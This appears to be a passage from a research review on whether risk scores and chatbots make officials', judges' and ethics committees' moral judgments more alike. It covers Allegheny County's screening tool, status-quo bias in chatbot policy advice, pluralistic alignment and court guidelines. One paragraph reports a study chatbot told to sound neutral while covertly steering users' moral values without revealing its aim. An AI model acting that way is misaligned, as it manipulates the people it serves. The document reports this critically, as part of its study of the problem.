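The researchers later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly relying on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually alert to discrimination, so officials might behave differently when there has been no recent scandal.

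These experiments used predictions, and a prediction that a teacher will do badly leaves open the moral question of whether to dismiss her. A chatbot can recommend dismissal and draft the letter. Few experiments have had officials decide hardship cases with a language model. The nearest evidence comes from other professions, such as the Pakistani judges who used JudgeGPT and the analysts who usually chose whichever method their AI assistant favoured.

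### A child-welfare score in Pittsburgh

Much more is known about officials who work with a risk score. Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016, which the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes as the first of its kind in child welfare.

Pennsylvania classes each reported concern about a child as either alleged abuse or a lesser concern, such as neglect or truancy. The county must investigate alleged abuse, but call screeners decide whether to investigate lesser concerns, subject to a supervisor's approval. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that before 2016 screeners could look up a family's history in county databases, including arrests and earlier foster care, but had little guidance on how to use it. Screeners also rarely learned what happened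 to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to improve their decisions.

The tool turns those records into a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the child will end up in foster care. For some families it replaces the number with a recommendation:

| Family | Recommendation | To override it |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve |
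| Score below 11, with no child under 12 | Don't investigate | No special approval |
| All others | None; the screener sees the score | – |

These settings are an example of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis described. Somebody decided that leaving a high-risk family alone should take more effort than investigating a low-risk one, which is a moral judgment about whether it is worse to miss a child in danger or to intrude on a harmless home. Since the scale has 20 bands, moving the upper cutoff by one point could change the recommendation for about one family in twenty, whereas a screener who changed her mind about the same question would affect only her own calls.

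Screeners often disagreed with the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they accepted 61% of its recommendations to investigate, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). That figure overstates the tool's influence, because screeners would have investigated some of those families without it.

Overriding a score is sometimes justified. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills with a similar tool elsewhere, notes that a child with a long history of contact with child protection would probably get a high score even if the new call alleged nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. A child with that tool's top score had a 48% chance of being removed from home within two years, so slightly more than half of such children would stay with their families during that time.

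Staff in Allegheny also seem to have noticed when the tool was wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault caused it to show some incorrect scores. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of the results, screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was incorrect. This is evidence against automation bias in an office where decisions had real consequences. The test was limited, though, because the fault affected few cases and most of the scores shown were close to the correct ones.

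### Whether the screeners became more alike

The county hoped the tool would make decisions more consistent, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince checked whether it had. They looked at the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 calls both before and after its introduction. For each screener, they estimated how often she chose to investigate and how often later events supported her choices, adjusting for differences between the families. They then compared how much the screeners differed from each other in the two periods.

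The differences between screeners did not change significantly on any of these measures. Ten of the 11 screeners became more accurate in choosing which families to investigate. The spread in their accuracy fell slightly, but this could be due to chance.

This is one of the few direct measurements of whether officials grow more alike when they share an algorithm, but it is weak. A standard test comparing two groups of 11 people would detect a fall in the standard deviation only if it were about 48% or more. Following the same people over time helps somewhat, but a fall of a fifth or a quarter could easily have gone unnoticed. All 11 had also formed their habits before the tool arrived. New recruits, who have never done the job without a score, might rely on it more. The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince,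 2023), examined an updated version of the tool and found that the investigation rate had risen by about two percentage points, mostly among families the tool rated high-risk. Consistency between screeners was no longer among its stated goals.

Screening decisions did become more consistent between Black and white children. Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated Black children more often than white children with the same risk score, which Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated retrospectively for those cases. After its introduction, the gap shrank by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. Two of the three authors disclose that they had helped to build the tool, though the county did not commission the analysis.

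*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that seems to show the opposite. It found that the tool's own recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this compares real decisions with hypothetical ones, because the county never let the tool decide alone. Both findings could be correct. Screeners with the tool may have treated the two groups more equally than screeners without it did, and more equally than the tool would have alone. If so, the overrides helped reduce the disparity, and a county that pressed its staff to agree with the score more often could lose some of that benefit.

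The experiment by Grimon and Mills further supports combining an algorithm's score with workers' own judgement. Teams of workers heard the full account of the call read aloud before looking at the score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the study, teams with access to the score had fewer children later hospitalised with injuries and smaller racial disparities. The score seems to have let workers concentrate on other details of the allegation.

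Allegheny County says that supervisors have "full discretion" over these decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that all ten policy documents it examined on controversial risk tools in the United States stressed human discretion in this way. Such a statement proves little on its own, since an agency could make it even if its staff accepted every recommendation. The rate at which staff override recommendations is much better evidence, and any office that adopts a chatbot could publish it.

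### Chatbots that favour existing policy

Officials also ask for advice about what the rules should be. *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (Wynes, Shah and Milardović, 2026) tests whether chatbots judge a policy differently when it already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of questions, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

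The researchers built 24 scenarios of this kind, which set lower emissions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. They put the resulting 4,800 questions to six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the 28,800 answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

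On average, the chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new, so they were about twice as likely to back an existing policy. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that they were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. The averages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, which is (0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66). The published figure is probably higher because the researchers' statistical model compared similar scenarios with each other.

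Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. An office would therefore gain little protection by consulting a second company's chatbot.

The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. In both versions of the wind turbine example, answering "no" leaves things as they are, so the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in several older models would look like a preference for existing policy. Asking whether to keep the pause, so that "yes" preserves it, would help separate the two explanations. A staffer who asks whether to repeal something gets the same advice under either explanation.

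Other tests had similar results. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) asked models to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, each time describing a different split as the current one. All the models favoured whichever split was described as current, though GPT-4o less than the others. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in moral dilemmas extended to policy questions, such as whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health.

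The chatbots had no information about whether the bird policy was working, so the fact that it existed was weak grounds for doubling their support. Some caution about change is still reasonable, because an existing policy may have survived earlier objections, people may have planned their lives around it, and replacing it costs money. Wynes and colleagues do not want developers to remove the bias altogether. Human advisers favour the status quo too, and these percentages don't show whether chatbots do so more.

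### What the tilt would do to many offices

Chatbots that share a preference for existing policy would not necessarily make offices more alike. Suppose one county forgives overpayments caused by honest mistakes and a neighbouring county reclaims them all. If both ask such a chatbot whether to change, it will tend to advise each to keep its policy, and the difference will remain. A chatbot that favoured forgiveness would make the two counties' policies more alike.

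Chatbot advice could reduce the variety of policies that offices try next. Suppose ten offices all reclaim every overpayment, and each has an independent 20% chance of trying a more lenient policy. The chance that at least one of them will try it is 89%. If chatbot advice halves each office's chance, that falls to 65%. If they all follow one chatbot that consistently advises against the change, it falls to zero, and the offices get stuck, as Zollman's researchers did.

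The tilt also lets whoever writes the question influence the advice. If a pilot scheme for forgiving debts is about to expire, one official can ask whether to end it and another whether to introduce a permanent version. They are describing the same choice but may well get opposite advice.

Language models tend to favour some causes over others when they divide public money. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models shared a tilt for both countries, which the study attributes to training text that covers the housing crisis and youth unemployment much more than pensions and long-term health spending. The main divide was between models that concentrated the money and models that spread it around, rather than between Western and Chinese models. The cause of the tilt is less certain than the pattern,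 because the study compared finished models and did not vary their training text. If the pattern holds more widely, finance ministries that asked a model for a first draft of a budget would start from similar priorities whatever their countries needed.

### Hospital and research ethics committees

A loss of moral variety should matter most in ethics committees, because many of them exist to bring different outlooks to one case. A hospital committee might advise on whether to keep a man on a ventilator when his son wants treatment to continue for religious reasons and his daughter says he would have hated it. Doctors, nurses, a chaplain, a lawyer and a member of the public may all take part. Research ethics committees decide whether studies on people may go ahead. American federal rules require each to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist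 and somebody from outside the institution.

There is little evidence about AI advice in these settings. The comparisons of models with people described so far did not use committees' own cases, so they do not show whether models would agree with hospital committees, or with each other, about such cases. There is also no measurement like the one from Allegheny of whether committee members' judgments become more alike once they use a chatbot.

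Russo and colleagues found that, in everyday dilemmas, models appeal to autonomy far more often than people do. Autonomy is also central to medical ethics, but it competes with preventing harm, doing good and treating patients fairly. Suppose a daughter asks doctors not to tell her elderly father that he is dying, because in their family the children carry the burden of such news. A model that strongly favoured autonomy would probably advise asking the father what he wants to know. Many ethicists would agree, but a committee that started from that advice might spend less time on what the family's custom means to him. It is not yet known whether models favour autonomy in clinical cases, and doctors may favour it too.

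A committee could lose variety in its members' reasoning without ever deciding as a group to use AI. If each member privately asks the same chatbot about the ventilator case before the meeting, the chaplain and the lawyer may arrive with the same list of considerations. The committee would still satisfy the rules on membership, and in the minutes its agreement would look like the result of independent thought. A loaded word in the written summary of the case, such as "futile" to describe further treatment, could also tilt the chatbot's answer for everyone who pastes the summary in.

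Research ethics also has a good argument for uniformity. When a study runs at several hospitals, separate committees may make conflicting demands about the same consent form, which delays the research without clearly protecting anyone. Since January 2020, US federal rules have required most federally funded studies at multiple US sites to use a single committee. Regulators deliberately gave up some independent scrutiny, although the single committee still has at least five members who can disagree.

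A useful test would use cases that committees have already discussed, with a record of each member's view before the meeting and the committee's final advice. Researchers could then give the same case summaries to models from several companies and compare the range of their answers with the range among members. Comparing models only with the final advice would miss disagreement among members, because a committee that split four to three can issue the same recommendation as one that agreed at once. The comparison would still be limited because members often meet the patient or the family and learn things that a written summary can't reproduce.

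## Measures to keep moral judgment varied, and how they have fared

An ethics committee whose members all consult the same chatbot before a meeting could try to keep their judgments varied by choosing a chatbot that offers more than one view, asking members to write down their own opinions first, or adopting rules about which systems they use. Researchers have tested changes to models and to conversations, but seldom on moral questions, and they have hardly ever checked whether a group's judgments stayed varied. Most of the institutional measures are still proposals.

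### Models that hold more than one view

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to reflect or present a range of reasonable values instead of one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate its main forms with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- **Showing the range.** The model sets out the positions that people reasonably hold, such as expanding widely, expanding with exemptions, and leaving things as they are. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
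- **Letting users steer.** The model follows a priority that the user names, such as access for people with limited mobility.
- **Matching the spread.** If 50% of people want a wide expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers split the same way over many runs.

A model that shows everyone the same range of positions exposes them to the objections that Mill wanted people to hear, but any position it omits is omitted for everyone. Steering a model towards each user's values preserves the differences between strict and lenient officers, but neither may hear the other side. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people read several AI advisers' answers and then chose advisers for new tasks. Their preferences shifted towards advisers that recommended what their own values favoured.

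Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related topics. Only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real group of people to check the model against, and only four of those dealt with showing a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed separate models for different communities and another to combine their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this system relies on each community model representing its community well, which is hard to test.

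A model can match a population's overall opinion perfectly and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a population is made up of two equal groups, with 80% of one and 20% of the other preferring option A. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall 50–50 split, but it would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Similarly, a chatbot could reproduce a country's overall division over euthanasia while giving believers the answers of atheists.

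### Sampling values from people's reasons

Russo and colleagues tried to close the gap they had found between models' moral judgments and people's. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Count how often each of 60 values appears in the reasons people gave across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these shares for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that always add up to 100%. A setting called the concentration parameter controls how far a topic may depart from the overall shares. The researchers set it to 10, which allows moderate departures.
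3. For a dilemma that 32 people judged, draw 32 value profiles from the shares for its topic. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put one profile into each prompt, and ask the model to judge the dilemma and explain its judgment using those values.

Each prompt gives the model different priorities to start from. In the case of the man who refuses to pay for his brother's degree, one prompt might give responsibility a weight of 0.5, harmony 0.3 and honesty 0.2, while the next puts compassion first.

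| | Without profiles | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from people's approval rate | 22 points | 8 points | – |
| Same gap where people disagreed most | 31 points | 5 points | – |
| Share of value mentions in the top ten | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Variety of values (normalised entropy) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Russo and colleagues report that agreement improved by 64.3% and value diversity rose by 13.1%. The rise in diversity closes about half the gap between AI and people.

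The 22-point gap in the first row is for the researchers' panel of ten models, which did only one point better than the best single model. Telling models which values to weigh therefore worked much better than mixing models from different companies. Other kinds of prompt also did little. The gap was 29 points when the researchers told a model to answer as a person of a given age and gender, and adding an estimate of political leaning only reduced it to 27. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, instead of the 60 specific values, brought no improvement.

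The test favoured the method because the value shares came from comments on the same dilemmas that the researchers used to measure success. The method therefore already used information about the people it was meant to match, and it might do less well with people from outside that forum.

The variety also appears only over many runs, whereas most users ask once. Each would get an answer based on one randomly drawn set of priorities and might not know that others were possible. This could still preserve disagreement across a population. Suppose opinion is evenly split and 30% of people adopt the chatbot's answer. If that answer is always approval, the split becomes 65–35, but if the mix of answers matches public opinion, it stays at 50–50.

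In a benefits office, the same feature could give two families with identical debts different outcomes because the software had randomly drawn different values. This is the noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want to remove. Russo and colleagues suggest putting several perspectives into one answer instead, but they did not test this.

A cruder approach is to steer a model away from the answers models usually produce. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports that one such technique raised the variety of meaning in creative writing by 85% to 167%, and that most of the 16 people who tried it were willing to use its strong version for several kinds of task. It would be risky for moral advice, where an answer is often common because it is right.

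### Several assistants for one person

Giving people more than one assistant has had some success in keeping their writing varied. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write essays with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles, on questions such as what students should learn at school. AI help improved the essays, and those written with two assistants kept more variety of ideas than those written with one. The two assistants were also different models, so it is unclear whether the roles or the models made the difference.

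When people consult several AI advisers before making a decision, the effect depends on how much the advisers agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement left people confused.

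The researchers had deliberately picked advisers that differed on individual cases. Commercial chatbots may differ much less in their arguments, as Kim and colleagues found when models from five companies wrote about public questions. An officer who consulted three of them might mistake one shared opinion for three independent ones. Assigning one assistant to argue against the others could help more than adding a fourth, but nobody has tested this on cases where people disagree about values rather than facts.

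### Questions instead of verdicts

An assistant that asks questions leaves the judgment to the user. In *Thinking Assistants* (2023), 80 people used different kinds of assistant. They reflected more often when the assistant combined questions with expert knowledge than when it only gave advice or only asked questions without expert knowledge.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) tested a chatbot for big decisions, such as whether to quit a job or care for a family member. The chatbot adapted its questions to how each user was already thinking, and users kept their own mix of reasoning, emotion and intuition. An ordinary model pushed all of them towards reasoning. This is evidence that a chatbot's design can affect how alike people's styles of thinking become, but it doesn't cover what they decided.

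Questions can also steer people, because whoever chooses the questions also chooses which considerations come up. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* moved people's ratings towards the middle. Its instructions were to sound neutral, avoid taking sides, end each round with a key question and never reveal which way it was guiding the user. The assistants that Rahman and colleagues told not to recommend anything had no hidden aim, but they still briefly shifted users' values.

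Warning people may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people wrote with an assistant biased towards one side of a debate. Most did not notice its influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

A small pilot suggests that consulting AI may broaden the range of perspectives a person mentions. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. The nine who had to consult AI mentioned 2.3 kinds of perspective on average, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. They did not raise significantly more kinds of counterargument, and most people in every group favoured telling customers. Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so they may have differed from the start. Even if AI does lead each person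 to mention more perspectives, people's answers could become more alike if everyone adds the same legal and technical points.

### Deciding before seeing advice

There is better evidence for having people make their own judgment before they see advice. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. About half the participants saw its rating before giving their own judgment, and the others judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong ratings harmed participants' judgments more when participants saw them before judging.

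The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Officials see its rating and press a button to confirm or change it, so they never have to record a view of their own. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The agreement rate also covers prisoners rated lower-risk, so it does not prove that officials accept whatever the system says.

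Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with similar results. Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' pretrial behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues found that people choosing ingredients for a low-carbohydrate meal followed wrong AI advice less often if they had answered before seeing it.

All these tasks had a right answer, and the researchers measured accuracy rather than variety. But if deciding first makes people give advice less weight, it should protect variety too. In the earlier equation, replacing a shared adviser with different ones raised the remaining spread of views only from 0.70 to 0.76. Halving the weight people give the shared adviser, from 0.3 to 0.15, would raise it to 0.85, so reducing reliance on advice could preserve more variety than diversifying the advice.

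It is unknown whether deciding first would halve the weight people give to moral advice, because none of the moral-advice experiments described earlier compared judging before seeing the advice with judging after. In one of Landes and colleagues' experiments, people judged first and the advice still changed their judgments considerably.

Having people decide before they consult AI may also do little to keep their reasoning varied. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, describe an observational study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen. Judges there chose the outcome and then had a language model write the justification, so the arguments were not their own. A rule that protected both verdicts and reasoning would require judges to write a few sentences explaining their view before opening the chatbot. Those notes would also give the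 court a record of how much its judges disagreed beforehand.

### What courts and offices could change

Buying from different suppliers is the most obvious protection against monoculture, but no court or agency described here has tested it. Comparisons of models suggest that it would preserve differences in verdicts better than differences in reasons. Using several suppliers would still keep one company's mistake from reaching every office, and comparing their results would provide useful evidence.

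Another proposal is to change how software presents AI answers to judges. Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case he collected many answers from several models and looked for a "common core". Nielsen and colleagues recommend software that shows many answers side by side, because a single answer can anchor a judge's thinking. They demonstrate existing tools but report no trial with judges. The answers outside the common core would be the most useful for keeping judgment varied.

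Offices could also reward people for adding to what the AI gives them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who were paid for originality produced more varied AI-assisted writing than people paid for technical quality, mainly through their own edits. The writing of those paid for originality was still less varied than writing by people without AI. An office that tried this would have to reward officers for noticing considerations the chatbot had missed, since paying them for unusual verdicts would be unfair to families.

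The cheapest measure is to monitor how much officers differ in their decisions and reasons, which would also show whether the other measures are needed. Allegheny County's first evaluation did this for its screeners' decisions, but none of the studies described here did it for a court or office that uses a language model.

### What the rules for courts say

Some of the most detailed guidance comes from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), whose *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are recommendations, not law. Under the guidelines, AI output never binds judges, who may opt out of receiving suggestions and need not explain why they departed from one. If judges had to explain only their disagreements, following the advice would be the easier choice. Courts should record their use of AI, and the parties have a right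 to know which parts of a decision it assisted.

CEPEJ also wants courts to be able to change suppliers, which keeps them from depending on one company but does not stop them all from choosing the same one. CEPEJ prefers tools made for courts and under public control, and it expects AI to make decisions measurably more consistent. A country that gave every judge the same well-designed official tool could follow the guidelines fully and still have a monoculture.

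Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent tribunal includes the right to a human judge, but that keeping a human involved will often not be enough. She notes that a judge can end up ignoring evidence that an AI summary leaves out, and that checking the summary thoroughly would take as long as doing the work without AI. She also warns of "epistemic capture", in which tools that favour the most common ways of solving problems gradually displace other ways of judging. Her non-binding recommendations include letting judges choose their own AI tools and publishing key information about those tools.

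Canadian guidance forbids judges to delegate decisions to a clerk or a computer program, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. One Canadian court also promises to consult the public before using AI in its judgments. New South Wales goes further and bars judges from using generative AI to formulate their reasons, analyse evidence or even proofread a judgment. This ban would keep judges from writing with a shared model, although they may still use one for research if they verify the results. England and Wales does not generally require judges to disclose their use of AI.

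The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Such systems will have to meet strict requirements, including human oversight. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Because the definition depends on a system's intended use, it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that a judge consults.

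### Many humans deciding with one model

Requiring a human to make each decision does not by itself prevent homogenisation, which occurs across many decisions. If a hundred judges consult the same model, give its answer some weight, think the case over and sign their own judgments, they have all obeyed the rule, but their views have still moved closer together.

The rule has some value because it prevents the extreme case in which the model's answer becomes the judgment, and it keeps judges practised at making decisions. A right to opt out helps more directly, since judges who never see the model's advice are not influenced by it.

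A rule aimed directly at homogenisation would have to take account of what other judges are doing. It could limit how many courts rely on one model, or require courts to publish how much their judges' reasons vary. None of the rules above does either. CEPEJ asks courts to evaluate their AI tools regularly, but one of its tests of success is greater consistency, so a court could record a loss of moral variety as an improvement.
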